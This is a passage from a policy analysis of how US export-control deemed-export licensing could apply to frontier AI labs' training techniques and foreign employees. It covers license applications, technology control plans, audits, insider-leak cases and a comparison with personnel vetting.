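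Mayer Brown had suggested that BIS be more open by using its temporary 0Y521 category to publish the technical thresholds that concerned it. BIS had apparently not done so by early December 2026, and had issued no general rule on foreign employees' access to models.

The November rule on remote access did not fill the gap, since it covers chips and servers, according to the agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule also did not address the legal dispute, because shipping a chip is plainly an export and BIS did not have to claim that using one over the internet is too.

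### Licensing staff at short notice

The worldwide shutdown is weaker evidence about staff licensing than it appears. Anthropic turned the models off for everyone because it could not check its customers' nationality. An employer can find out its staff's immigration status, and could in principle have worked out within days which of them the requirement covered. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it might collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably so that it could do the same for customers if necessary.

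The June 12 letter offered the foreign staff individual licenses, with a separate application for each person. Such applications take people and time to process, even though the government can impose a license requirement in an afternoon. Two weeks after the letter, Lutnick exempted all the foreign staff from the requirement on Mythos 5. As far as is publicly known, BIS did not approve or refuse a license for any of them. The episode therefore provides no evidence that BIS could have vetted a lab's foreign workforce quickly, and the blanket exemption suggests that officials did not think it necessary to try.

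A requirement on training techniques would raise different problems. Anthropic could cut off and restore access to a model by changing permissions on its servers, but it could not remove a training recipe from the memory of the people who developed it. To comply with a similar letter about the recipe, a lab would have to stop colleagues from discussing it in meetings, chats and code reviews, and managers would have trouble knowing whether they had succeeded.

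The government would, however, have a stronger legal case. An unpublished recipe is technology and explaining it is a release, so the two steps that made the June letter so doubtful would not be in dispute. A lab would also have fewer allies. Losing Fable 5 inconvenienced customers around the world, and one of them went to court within two weeks, but no customer would have noticed if the government had barred the same employees from learning a training technique.

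## How an employer gets and keeps a license for a foreign employee

Anthropic's foreign staff never had to use the ordinary licensing process, which developed around engineers in chip plants and aircraft factories. To see how it might work at an AI lab, suppose BIS had put the San Francisco lab's training recipe on the control list, with a license requirement for China, before the lab recruited the Chinese visa holder.

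### Hiring and the visa petition

The lab cannot lawfully avoid the problem by hiring only American citizens. Under 8 U.S.C. 1324b, an employer with more than three employees may not discriminate by citizenship status, in hiring or firing, against citizens, refugees, asylees and most green card holders. The deemed export rule exempts almost exactly the same people, so the lab has no export-control reason to turn them away. The statute allows such discrimination where another law, a regulation or a government contract requires it, but the EAR never require an employer to prefer citizens.

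Because the visa holder is outside the protected group, Section 1324b would not stop the lab from passing her over to avoid applying for a license. But other bans on national-origin discrimination would still apply, and the lab could not treat a Chinese name or birthplace as a sign that someone probably needs a license.

In April 2023 the Justice Department published guidance telling exporters how to follow both sets of rules. It advised them to keep export checks separate from Form I-9, which every new employee in the United States completes to prove the right to work. General Motors had combined the two and required green card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start. The company agreed that month to pay $365,000 in civil penalties. The passports served no export purpose, because a green card holder needs no license.

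A lab could avoid this mistake by asking everyone hired for a sensitive job one yes-or-no question: are you a US citizen, a permanent resident, a refugee or an asylee? Only people who answered no would have to list their citizenships and foreign residencies.

The lab would also have to consider export law when it sponsored her visa. Upadhyay (2026) explains in *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* that an employer filing an H-1B petition for a skilled worker must certify on Form I-129 either that the worker needs no export license for the technology she will see, or that the employer will get one before giving her access. Upadhyay, an immigration lawyer, warns companies not to treat this as a routine checkbox. She lists "certain AI model training parameters" among the things that may need authorization, although no current control list entry appears to name them.

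The certification reflects whether a license is required on the day the employer signs it. If BIS began controlling the recipe six months after the lab filed the petition, the lab would need a license it had certified as unnecessary. A recent graduate working on a student visa usually has no such petition, so her employer never has to make the certification.

### What goes into the application

The lab applies through BIS's online portal and must file a separate application for each person. If an application lists several people, BIS returns it without acting on it. The lab submits the form with copies of the employee's passport, visa and work authorization, along with a resume, a letter of explanation and its technology control plan. The form also requires a dollar value for the export, and BIS accepts $1.

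The lab has to identify the technology in the letter by its control list entry and describe what she will do with it more specifically than "for research purposes." BIS wants to know which products she will work on, whom she will work with, how she will receive the technology, and what the company expects to gain from employing her. The lab must give the exact address where she will learn the recipe and any other sites she is likely to move to. It also has to say briefly whether comparable technology is available abroad.

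The hardest part for an AI lab would be the "technical scope", which defines and limits what the lab may show the employee. A chip plant can name a production line and its machines, but a research team may not know which techniques it will be using in six months, because it hasn't invented them yet. With a narrow scope, the employee might need a new license every time the techniques changed, while officials might reasonably reply that a broad one, such as "methods for training language models", sets no limit.

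The resume includes much more than an employer normally collects. It covers her schools, every job and its address, her research and publications, and any military service, including her rank and what she did. The lab must explain any gaps and give her place of birth and every citizenship and permanent residency she holds. It should also mention ties to the United States, such as family or property. BIS decided in 2006 that birthplace should not determine who needs a license, but it asks about birthplace once someone needs one.

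Lawyers advise employers to collect even more information. Torres Trade Law's *Guide To Foreign Person "Deemed Export" Licenses* (2021) suggests a map of the building that marks the employee's desk, the locks and cameras, the conference rooms where people discuss controlled work, and the printers that might print it. It also suggests asking whether the employee could do her job without seeing the controlled technology. An assembly worker may well be able to, but a researcher hired to improve the recipe plainly could not.

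### Who reviews it, and for how long

A BIS licensing officer handles the application and may refer it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Intelligence agencies can also contribute. A BIS unit gathered information on the foreign parties to 629 applications in fiscal 2023, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for that year.

The other departments have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee and then, if necessary, to a panel of assistant secretaries. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* explains that the government may pause the review clock in only a few situations, such as when it is waiting for the applicant to answer a question. Disputes are uncommon. In fiscal 2023, the committee reviewed 614 of nearly 38,000 applications and sent 45 of those to the panel.

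BIS's stated policy is to approve a deemed export application if it finds no "unacceptable risk" that the technology will reach unauthorized users or uses, and if the employer accepts the conditions. It also considers the licensing policy for the technology concerned, which could matter more than anything in the employee's resume. If BIS controlled training techniques with a presumption of denial for China, an application for a Chinese national with a spotless record might still be denied.

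BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 says the agency processed about 30,500 applications of all kinds in calendar 2025 and took 62 days on average, up from 60 days in 2024 and 38 in fiscal 2023. BIS points out that 62 days is well within the 90-day statutory benchmark and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work.

Exporters report longer waits. The US-China Business Council (2026), which represents American companies doing business with China, reported applications pending for one to two years. Most of the companies it surveyed said that comparable licenses used to take one to three months. CSIS, a Washington think tank, also found waits far longer than the official average, though its sample leaned toward chip exporters. The surveys and the official figure can both be right, because BIS's average covers only finished applications, so an application that has been pending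 for 18 months doesn't affect the average until BIS decides it.

Applications for exports of all kinds to China took about 77 days on average in fiscal 2022, and officials approved 69.9 percent of them, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. Across all countries, BIS approved 85 percent of applications in fiscal 2023, returned 13 percent without action and denied 2 percent. None of these figures shows how long an application for a Chinese employee takes.

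The clearest figures on deemed exports in the public audits are from two decades ago, when refusals were very rare. BIS approved 822 of 825 requests in fiscal 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office's audit *Export Controls* (2002). Chinese nationals received 73 percent of that year's licenses, according to a summary of the audit by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The next year, deemed exports made up 40 percent (about 310) of the 777 licenses that BIS approved for China.

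An approval rate above 99 percent could mean that officials approved applications with little scrutiny, that employers applied only for people they expected to pass, or that license conditions resolved most concerns. We can't tell which from the rate alone. The figures also predate the much stricter policy toward China that began around 2018, so they would be a poor guide to how BIS would treat a Chinese researcher at a frontier lab in 2026.

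### While the application is pending

Just Security points out that the lab can employ her in the meantime but must not give her access to the training recipe. She could work on anything published or uncontrolled, such as the lab's open-source tools, but couldn't attend her own team's meeting to plan its next training run.

Employers can get this wrong even when they know the rule. In 2014 Intevac, a California company that makes equipment for producing hard drives, agreed to pay $115,000 to settle BIS charges involving a Russian employee. The company had let him see controlled technology without a license. When it realized he needed one, it applied but did not cut off his access while it waited.

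### Keeping the license

BIS licenses are generally valid for four years, according to the agency's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024). A deemed export license comes with three standard conditions:

- **A yearly report.** The lab tells BIS whether her visa, immigration status or job has changed. If she has left, it must say why and where she has gone, if it knows.
- **A written promise.** She certifies that she understands the license and will not pass on the technology without any authorization that the EAR require.
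- **Internal procedures.** The lab sets up controls that keep her within the license, and its export compliance managers are responsible for making sure she follows them.

The approval is also valid only while her visa and work authorization are. BIS complains in its guidelines that employers often report "no change" when a document has expired, which can put them in violation. If she gets a green card, the lab uploads a copy and the reporting ends.

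The government looks closely at the foreign employee once, then relies mainly on her employer to report on her visa and job. The standard report does not cover new debts, new foreign contacts or long trips home, which a clearance investigator would want to know about.

### A technology control plan for an AI lab

The lab submits a technology control plan with an employee's license application to keep the recipe from reaching her unlicensed colleagues, since the license alone doesn't prevent that. The Bureau of Industry and Security looks for six elements in the plan, and the table shows what each might mean at a lab.

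| Element | At an AI lab |
|---|---|
| Management commitment | A senior executive has the authority to delay a project over an access problem |
| Physical security | Teams discuss the recipe in closed rooms and wipe the whiteboards |
| Information security | The recipe has its own repository and chat channels, with a log of who opens them |
| Personnel screening | The lab records who needs a license, who has one and what it covers, and checks names against government lists |
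| Training and awareness | Engineers learn which details they may not mention to whom |
| Self-evaluation | Someone regularly compares the licenses with the actual permissions |

Code is the easiest to control, since repositories already have permissions. But a lab that keeps all its code in one repository would have to separate the recipe from the rest. A short configuration file may list the proportions of a data mixture, while the reasons for them are scattered across code reviews, test results and comments by people who have since changed teams. The lab would also have to limit what its search tools and AI coding assistants can retrieve for each person.

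Chat is harder to control. New members of a channel can often read years of old messages, so the lab would have to review the history before adding someone, or start a new channel. People also post material in the wrong channels. An engineer who asks for help in a general channel and attaches a graph showing the learning-rate settings may release controlled technology to every foreign person who reads the message. A log of who opened the message would help, because being able to access it is not enough to make it a release.

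In meetings, the plan depends on people's judgment. The organizer can check the invitation list against the list of licenses and keep recordings and automatic transcripts out of shared folders. But a meeting about a broken data pipeline might turn to why the team wants more code in the data mixture. Someone would then have to notice and ask a colleague to leave in front of everyone. Most engineers would hate doing that, and some wouldn't do it.

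Licensed employees complicate things further because each license has its own scope. Three Chinese researchers on one team might be allowed to know three different parts of the recipe. A lab would be strongly tempted to put everyone with a license on one project and keep everyone without one off it. This is simpler to police, but wasteful if the best person for the job is in the other group.

The law also limits how employers can screen staff. Just Security notes that a California employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must generally tell that person the nature and scope of the inquiry, get their written permission and let them ask for a copy of the report. These requirements make it hard to check for ties to a foreign intelligence service.

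### Audits and penalties

The licensing system depends on employers to come forward. In a 2002 audit, GAO examined whether companies applied for licenses when they should and then obeyed the conditions, and found serious weaknesses in the controls. For example, BIS looked for people who might need licenses by screening visa applications filed overseas, which would miss anyone who changed immigration status while already in the country. The Commerce Department's inspectors later found that BIS was also not checking compliance on site.

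BIS's screening of visa applications then nearly stopped, falling from about 54,000 reviews in 2001 to 150 in 2009, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2011). GAO also found that from 2004 to 2009 the government issued about 1.05 million visas of the kinds GAO examined, while BIS licensed about 3,200 foreign nationals.

That gap shows how little information BIS had for finding employers who should have applied for a license and didn't. It doesn't show that a million people saw controlled technology illegally, because most of them would have worked with uncontrolled technology or come from countries for which no license was needed. The export certification on visa petitions, introduced in early 2011, was partly a response to these audits. It makes employers consider whether they need a license, but they still make that determination themselves.

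A more recent audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general (Commerce OIG 2024) concluded that licensing officers were adequately preventing improper approvals for China. The auditors sampled 76 of 17,801 approved applications and found none that broke the rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. This is reassuring about the officers' paperwork, but it doesn't cover what employees did with the technology afterwards or companies that never applied. The audit also pointed out that the October 2022 chip controls exempted deemed exports.

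Staffing is another weakness. GAO found in 2025 that BIS had done no long-term workforce planning since 2016, although its workload had grown a great deal (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says*, 2025). BIS officials said that unpredictable budgets discouraged them from planning beyond the next annual request. Such an agency would struggle to find licensing officers who could tell an important AI training technique from a routine one.

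BIS counts about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. But the cases it highlights involve items sent abroad, such as the $252 million penalty announced in February 2026 against Applied Materials, which had exported chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List. BIS also completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, nearly all of them to verify what had happened to a shipment. Checking shipments can't reveal what an employee learned in a conversation in the United States, because nothing was shipped.

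The best known recent case about employees arose under the State Department's weapons rules. Upadhyay cites Boeing's $51 million settlement over unauthorized transfers of defense data to foreign persons, including some of its own employees and contractors. Under the EAR, she writes, a willful violator can go to prison for up to 20 years, and the civil maximum is at least $374,000 per violation. Intevac paid less than a third of that amount in total.

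A fine of Intevac's size would be trivial for a frontier lab, and the chance of detection is probably low unless an employee complains or the company reports itself. Large companies often report themselves because they want to keep their export privileges and government contracts. A control on training techniques would have to rely far more on companies' fear of losing these than on inspections.

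### The general license of September 2024

BIS tried a lighter system on September 6, 2024, when it added controls on several advanced technologies but let employers share some of them with foreign staff without individual applications. Its *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) covers quantum computing, metal 3D printing and the GAAFET, a new type of transistor in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel. Chipmakers use these transistors in their most advanced products.

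The new controls apply to exports to every country, but for most of this technology BIS exempted foreign employees unless they are from a group of countries that raise security or arms-embargo concerns, including China and Russia. For employees from those countries, the rules depend on what they work on and when their employer hired them. The table shows how the rules apply to a Chinese citizen on a work visa who is not on any government list of restricted parties.

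| Technology | On staff by September 6, 2024 | Hired later |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum | Exempt if she already had access; no reports | General license, with reports |
| GAAFET | General license, with reports | Individual license |
| Metal 3D printing | Exempt if she already had access; no reports | Individual license |

A general license is a standing permission that anyone who meets its terms may use without applying. Both of these licenses were still in force in late November 2026, under General Order No. 6 in the regulations. The order excludes people on lists such as the Entity List, and employers must keep records of what they share.

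A general license still requires detailed reporting. eCFR's *Reporting on quantum deemed exports and deemed reexports* requires an employer working on quantum technology to send BIS the same information about each person that it would have put in a license application. Reports for each calendar year are due by February 1. When an employee leaves, the employer must report the departure within 30 days and say, if it knows, whether the employee is going to a job in one of the listed countries. BIS's *Reporting on GAAFET General License* (2024) sets the same 30-day limit for chip companies.

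BIS gave different reasons for the two licenses. For quantum computing, it wrote that talent was scarce worldwide and that more than half of the relevant American degrees went to temporary residents, so individual licensing would be "devastating" to progress. For GAAFET, it relied more on the companies, which had strong commercial reasons to guard the technology and already limited access, vetted employees and made them sign nondisclosure agreements. Both arguments apply fairly well to frontier AI labs, though BIS would have to check how carefully a particular lab vets people.

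BIS meant both licenses to be open to change. It asked employers what would happen if it withdrew the quantum license, including how many people would need individual licenses and whether companies would move research elsewhere. BIS can also require a license for one person's continued access if that person's report raises concerns, without making everyone else wait.

With a general license for training techniques, an employer wouldn't have to predict what its researchers will invent. The GAAFET license expressly covers future versions of the technology, and the quantum license covers whole control list entries. A license modeled on either one would also give BIS a list of the foreign nationals who work with the technology, which the auditors found it lacked.

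The choice between the two models would greatly affect researchers who change jobs. If BIS copied the GAAFET license, foreign staff already at a lab would keep their access and new hires would need individual licenses. A Chinese researcher who moved to a competitor might then lose access to the kind of work she does, unless BIS let her permission follow her. The BIS order covers people "already employed by entities" on the starting date, but it is not clear whether their permission would follow them to a new employer.

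The quantum version would let her change employers freely, but BIS would learn about her late. If she joined a quantum company in early January 2027, the company would not have to send BIS her resume until February 1, 2028. By then she could have worked with the controlled technology for almost 13 months, and an official who objected could only stop her from learning more.

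## Whether licensing could replace personnel vetting

BIS already reviews named individuals before they learn controlled technology, so officials could reasonably wonder whether AI labs need a separate vetting system.

They could do without one if four claims were true:

1. The people likely to leak a lab's techniques are mostly foreign persons in the legal sense.
2. A foreign person's latest citizenship or permanent residency shows which state would gain from a leak.
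3. License review judges the individual well enough.
4. A license still restrains someone who has already learned the technique.

Suppose BIS has defined training techniques, hard as that is, and has put them on the control list for China and several other countries.

### Whether the likely leakers are foreign persons

A foreign government can influence its own citizens in ways it can't influence most Americans. It can offer them a good job at home, appeal to their patriotism or threaten their parents. So it is natural to expect more leaks from foreign staff than from an equal number of Americans. But the deemed export rule exempts green card holders, even if their parents still live under that government.

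In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who worked as an engineer at OpenAI. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) describes the allegations. On September 30, a company security team swept a conference room where executives often discussed confidential research and product plans. The team found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television and hidden by toilet paper. Five days later, according to the FBI, a camera filmed Alfozan looking behind the television for the device, which was no longer there. The FBI also says he had used his wife's chatbot account to ask about building a recorder and encrypting the recordings.

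Prosecutors charged him with secretly recording conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with espionage. OpenAI said after the arrest that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that investigators now say they found dozens of recordings, many of which may contain trade secrets, and AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that prosecutors also allege a member of the Saudi royal family was recruiting him over WhatsApp for a job on an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia.

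Prosecutors have not shown that the recordings had anything to do with the Saudi contacts. A defense motion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) says the government admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over. On November 24 the judge, who had earlier ordered Alfozan held, released him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors asked the court to jail him again, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gave December 3 as the hearing date.

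For licensing, Alfozan's immigration status matters more than the outcome of his trial. Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) report in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*, a Washington Post article, that he had lived in the United States for more than a decade when he joined OpenAI in 2025, and that he had secured a green card. Once he had the green card, the deemed export rule did not apply to him, so OpenAI could have explained all of its techniques to him without a license, even if BIS had controlled every one.

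He might not have needed a license on a work visa either. Saudi Arabia is not under a US arms embargo, so a control limited to embargoed countries such as China would not have applied to him.

The case shows that a lab can face a serious suspected insider whom the licensing system would never have reviewed, though one unproven case can't show that most leakers have green cards. Outside AI, for example, the Justice Department charged Yuance Chen, a Chinese national and permanent resident living in Oregon, with acting as an agent of the Chinese government without notifying the attorney general. A lab could also have shown him controlled technology without a license.

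Other cases may support licensing. In March 2024 the Justice Department announced the indictment of Ding, a Google employee, on charges of stealing AI trade secrets while secretly affiliating himself with AI companies based in China. It described him as a Chinese national living in California, which could mean either a visa holder, who might need a license, or a green card holder, who would not. Counting the "foreign nationals" in such announcements will therefore overestimate how many of the accused the rule covers.

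The rule also depends on people being who they say they are. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that people using false identities had sought jobs there and that it expected more to try. An applicant who successfully poses as an American appears to need no license, but an investigator who checks whether she attended the school on her resume has some chance of catching her.

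### A model of how many leakers licensing would reach

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the difference in risk between foreign persons and everyone else. The inputs here are invented.

Let *p* be the share of a lab's staff who need licenses, and suppose each of them is *r* times as likely to leak as a colleague who doesn't. Give every colleague who needs no license a risk of 1. The staff who need licenses then contribute *pr* to the total risk, and the others contribute 1 − *p*. Licensing reaches this share of the likely leakers:

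*pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*)

Take a lab of 1,000 people in which 120 need licenses, so that *p* = 0.12.

| Relative risk (*r*) | Calculation | Likely leakers whom licensing reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 / 1.00 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.60 / 1.48 | 41% |
| 20 | 2.40 / 3.28 | 73% |

Licensing covers half of the likely leakers only if a visa holder is about 7.3 times as likely to leak as a colleague (*r* ≈ 7.3). Even if a visa holder were five times as likely, which would be a very large difference, most of the likely leakers would still need no license.

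License review may also fail to stop a leaker it reaches. If *r* is 5 and review stops half of the leakers it reaches, it prevents about 20 percent of leaks. A vetting program that covered all 1,000 employees would need to catch only one leaker in five to do as well.

The model so far assigns green card holders the same low risk as everyone else who needs no license. That is hard to defend if visa holders are a concern because of their ties to another country. Suppose 100 of the 880 people who need no license are green card holders from the same countries as the visa holders, and that both groups are 20 times as likely to leak as the remaining 780. The visa holders then contribute 2,400 units of risk, the green card holders 2,000 and everyone else 780. Licensing covers 2,400 of these 5,180 units, or 46 percent, compared with 73 percent in the table.

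That share would fall further as visa holders became permanent residents or citizens. Dwoskin and colleagues report that Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, called in April for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for foreign AI workers. Such a pathway would move people out of the licensing system faster without changing whom they know abroad.

Even if *r* were high, an employer could infer little from it about any one person. If 1 in 1,000 low-risk colleagues would leak in a given year, a visa holder 20 times as likely to leak would have a 2 percent chance of doing so. At that rate, about 118 of the 120 people who needed licenses would leak nothing that year.

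#### Evidence on the relative risk

Prosecutions are a poor guide to the true value of *r*. A list of defendants gives only part of the ratio. A researcher would also need to know how many people with each immigration status had similar access and did not leak, and would have to allow for where investigators had looked. According to C4ISRNET (2026), the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud under the "China Initiative" and then dropped nearly all the charges. An estimate of *r* based on those charges would have been much too high.

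Undetected leaks could bias the estimate in either direction. A professional intelligence service presumably gets caught less often than an angry employee who copies files on his last day. The known cases therefore understate *r* if such services mostly recruit foreign persons, and overstate it if they prefer citizens, who attract less suspicion. The specialists RAND consulted rated kinds of attack, not kinds of employee, so their ratings don't settle this.

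The answer also depends on what counts as a leak. There is no obvious reason to expect foreign staff to take know-how to rival American labs more often than their American colleagues do, and a visa tied to one employer may make them do it less. For leaks to foreign governments, *r* is probably above 1, since governments exploit ties to home, but none of this evidence shows that it is anywhere near 7.

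### Whether citizenship shows who would gain

The known allegations fit this claim better than the previous one. Prosecutors say Alfozan was in touch with Saudi officials, and the indictment of the Google employee concerned companies in China. In each case the country matched the man's nationality. Citizenship is also quicker for an employer to check than loyalty, and checking it takes less judgment.

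But governments also recruit foreigners. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel write that Beijing has targeted top international researchers with no ties to China. If one of them is a French citizen at an American lab, explaining the recipe to him is an export to France. Under the same rule, explaining it to a Chinese citizen who left because she despised her government is an export to China.

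Individual review happens only when a license is required, which weakens the defense that nationality is just a first filter for choosing whom to review. The dissident's employer has to apply for a license and can explain her circumstances, so the review can take account of her history. But if the recipe can go to France without a license, nobody applies, and the Frenchman's recruiters never come under review.

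BIS could fix that by requiring a license for foreign nationals from every country, as the June 2026 letter to Anthropic did. But it would then no longer use citizenship to predict who would gain, and it still would not review green card holders.

Choosing which countries to cover is also difficult, because the United States has security concerns about some governments that it doesn't treat as adversaries. The Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot* describes charges that the three men fraudulently obtained private information about Twitter users and gave it to Saudi officials. A control aimed at China would do nothing about a similar plot at an AI lab, and extending it to every government with an interest in American AI would cover most of the world.

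### Whether license review judges the individual

If Alfozan had been on a work visa in 2025 and had needed a license, the licensing officer would have seen an excellent resume, with degrees from MIT and Berkeley and five years at Meta. Dwoskin and colleagues also mention a part-time role at a venture capital fund that aims to expand the technology industry in the Middle East, which might have prompted a question. The officer could not have seen the message in which, prosecutors say, the Saudi royal told Alfozan that his country needed him more than the United States did, because it dates from May 2026, after he had started work.

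A license issued in 2025 would normally have lasted until 2029. In the meantime, OpenAI would have reported once a year on his visa and job, neither of which would necessarily have changed. In its filing, Anthropic warns of this kind of problem, saying that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join.

Vetting would not necessarily have done much better, because an employer can't read its staff's private messages. A good program could have required him to declare continuing contacts with foreign officials and removed his access if it found that he had hidden any, but it would still have needed a way to discover them.

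License review also has one advantage over a private background check, which is that BIS, unlike a lab, can ask the intelligence agencies what they know. Labs in California are further limited by the state's disclosure rules for outside background investigations. Khawam and Schnabel cite Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. Lyons told a Senate committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence at all, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't be shown to the candidate.

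So on the day of the application, BIS may know more than the lab does, but it may not use that information to judge the person. In 2001 it approved more than 99 percent of deemed export requests, and under a presumption of denial for China it might refuse nearly all requests for Chinese nationals. An official who approves or refuses almost every request wouldn't need to learn much about the person. For licensing to replace vetting, BIS would have to decide these cases mainly on the person's contacts and conduct, and have enough staff to investigate them.

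Government vetting also has staffing problems. The Pentagon recently turned to AI tools to check the ties to China of professors whose research it funds, after a watchdog criticized it for having too few people to do this work. Former intelligence officials and academics told C4ISRNET that the tools could get the timing and nature of research partnerships wrong and so obscure real espionage. David Cattler, who had run the agency that screens people for security clearances, said such tools were useful for finding patterns but that human analysts had to assess context and intent. BIS, which has never had many such analysts, would need them too.

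### Whether a license binds after the knowledge is shared

A licensed employee's written promise not to pass on the technology still binds her after she leaves the lab, but it is hard to enforce if she has moved to Beijing and doesn't plan to come back.

A lab's know-how can leave the country through an accepted job offer as easily as through a stolen file, and the royal who allegedly wrote to Alfozan was offering a job. Most people who go home to work have done nothing wrong, but they can't forget how they used to train models, and a new employer may be paying them largely for that experience. Once an engineer has started her new job, US officials can't tell whether she chose a data mixture from memory or worked it out again.

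Refusing a license avoids this problem only if BIS refuses before she has learned anything. If it declines to renew her license after four years, she keeps four years of knowledge and has a new reason to leave. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* makes a similar argument about researchers denied government grants on security grounds. A rejected researcher still has the idea and can look for money elsewhere. The refusal may also strengthen her belief that the idea is worth pursuing, because the government did not reject it on its merits. The article concludes that excluding researchers in this way, and then revoking their visas or residency, makes a hostile country more likely to acquire both the person and the technology.

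That conclusion seems too strong as a general rule, because some excluded researchers would have gone anyway and many others will never work for a hostile government. But exclusion can still do harm that a licensing officer, who sees one application at a time, has little reason to consider.

The better defense of licensing is that knowledge of training techniques goes out of date. At the rate of progress RAND cites, an engineer who lost access last December would know methods that her former colleagues had since improved a great deal. Cutting off her access therefore protects those improvements, even though it can't erase what she already knows. The lab gets the same benefit when it cuts off an employee because of something it found in its own vetting.

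### What licensing does that vetting doesn't

Licensing would still do three jobs that a vetting program can't do alone.

Licensing binds even companies that don't want to cooperate. No general law stops a lab from skipping vetting if it decides that vetting is too slow, too expensive or bad for morale, but the lab can't opt out of the EAR. The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official on President Trump's AI task force, promised to use export controls, among other tools, against AI companies that won't work with the government. His promise shows how effective the threat is, and how easily officials could use a power meant for controlling technology to settle other disputes with a company.

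Under licensing, a lab that willfully shares controlled technology without a license also commits a crime, whereas a lab that ignores its own vetting policy may face embarrassment. Individuals would be liable too. If BIS controlled a technique, an American citizen who flew to Shanghai and explained it would be making an unlicensed export, even though nobody had needed a license to teach it to him. If the technique were uncontrolled, prosecutors would have to rely on trade secret law or on how he obtained the information. The government would gain this advantage by putting the technique on the control list, even if it exempted every foreign employee in the United States from the deemed export requirement.

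Finally, licensing limits how many people know a technique. Vetting would rightly clear an honest employee, but she could still reveal the technique by talking too freely, losing a laptop or opening a malicious attachment. She couldn't reveal it if she had never learned it. But the deemed export rule limits exposure only for people who need a license, so Americans could still leak the technique in the same ways.

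The table compares the two approaches. The vetting column describes a good program, which a lab may or may not have.

| | Deemed export licensing | Personnel vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Foreign persons whose country requires a license for the technique | Anyone with sensitive access, including citizens and green card holders |
| What is examined | Resume, citizenships, the technique, licensing policy for the country and the employer's control plan | Identity, foreign contacts, travel, finances and conduct |
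| When | Before access, then a yearly report on visa and job | Before access, and continuously for the most sensitive jobs |
| What happens if the person fails | The lab may not share the technique but may keep employing her | The lab limits her access, moves her or lets her go |
| What happens if the lab ignores the result | Civil or criminal penalties | Usually nothing, unless a contract or another law requires vetting |

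### Vetting inside a control plan

Khawam and Schnabel want to use parts of both systems. Khawam spent more than a decade as a State Department lawyer and advised on export controls there, according to Just Security. The two would put graded vetting inside each lab's technology control plan. How closely a lab investigates someone would depend on the harm that person's access could do:

- **Most staff** would go through a check of immigration status and a search of government lists.
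- **People who query unreleased models**, or who test whether a model can help with weapons or hacking, would get a review of their "substantive contacts" with countries of concern.
- **The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards** would face the most rigorous scrutiny.

Khawam and Schnabel take this test from the State Department's weapons rules, under which nationality alone does not prohibit access to technical data. Like the similar test in the EAR, it covers regular travel, business ties, and continuing contact with a country's agents or nationals. For the most sensitive jobs, Khawam and Schnabel would borrow from the government's security clearance guidelines, which also cover financial vulnerability, and add a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

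Under Khawam and Schnabel's proposal, a lab would still have to apply for a license when a Chinese national's job required controlled technology, because Chinese nationals have no license exception comparable to those for nationals of partner countries. Weapons data would be harder to handle, since the State Department's policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals, and a lab can't always predict which of a model's answers will contain such data. Khawam and Schnabel would keep these employees out of tests designed to draw out weapons information, but wouldn't bar them from frontier models generally.

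One of the proposal's two weak points is that contact with "nationals" of a country is a very broad test. A Chinese researcher who calls her mother every Sunday and flies home for the New Year has both continuing contact and regular travel. If a lab disqualified her for this, it would in effect be screening by nationality. The test is useful only if someone also asks whom she sees and what they want from her.

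The other concerns whom the vetting covers. The article is about foreign-person employees, but a lab that vetted only them would repeat the deemed export rule's main mistake. Grading vetting by access doesn't require limiting it to foreign employees. A leaked recipe is equally dangerous whoever leaks it, and a lab that graded everyone by access would have examined an engineer with a green card and a sensitive job as closely as one on a visa.

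The three levels also barely cover training techniques, because Khawam and Schnabel are mainly worried about weights and what models might reveal. By their reasoning, someone who knows the whole recipe for the next model belongs near the top. That could include a large part of a research team, so a lab would have to either vet many people very thoroughly or let fewer of them see the whole recipe.

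### The help promised in Memorandum 11

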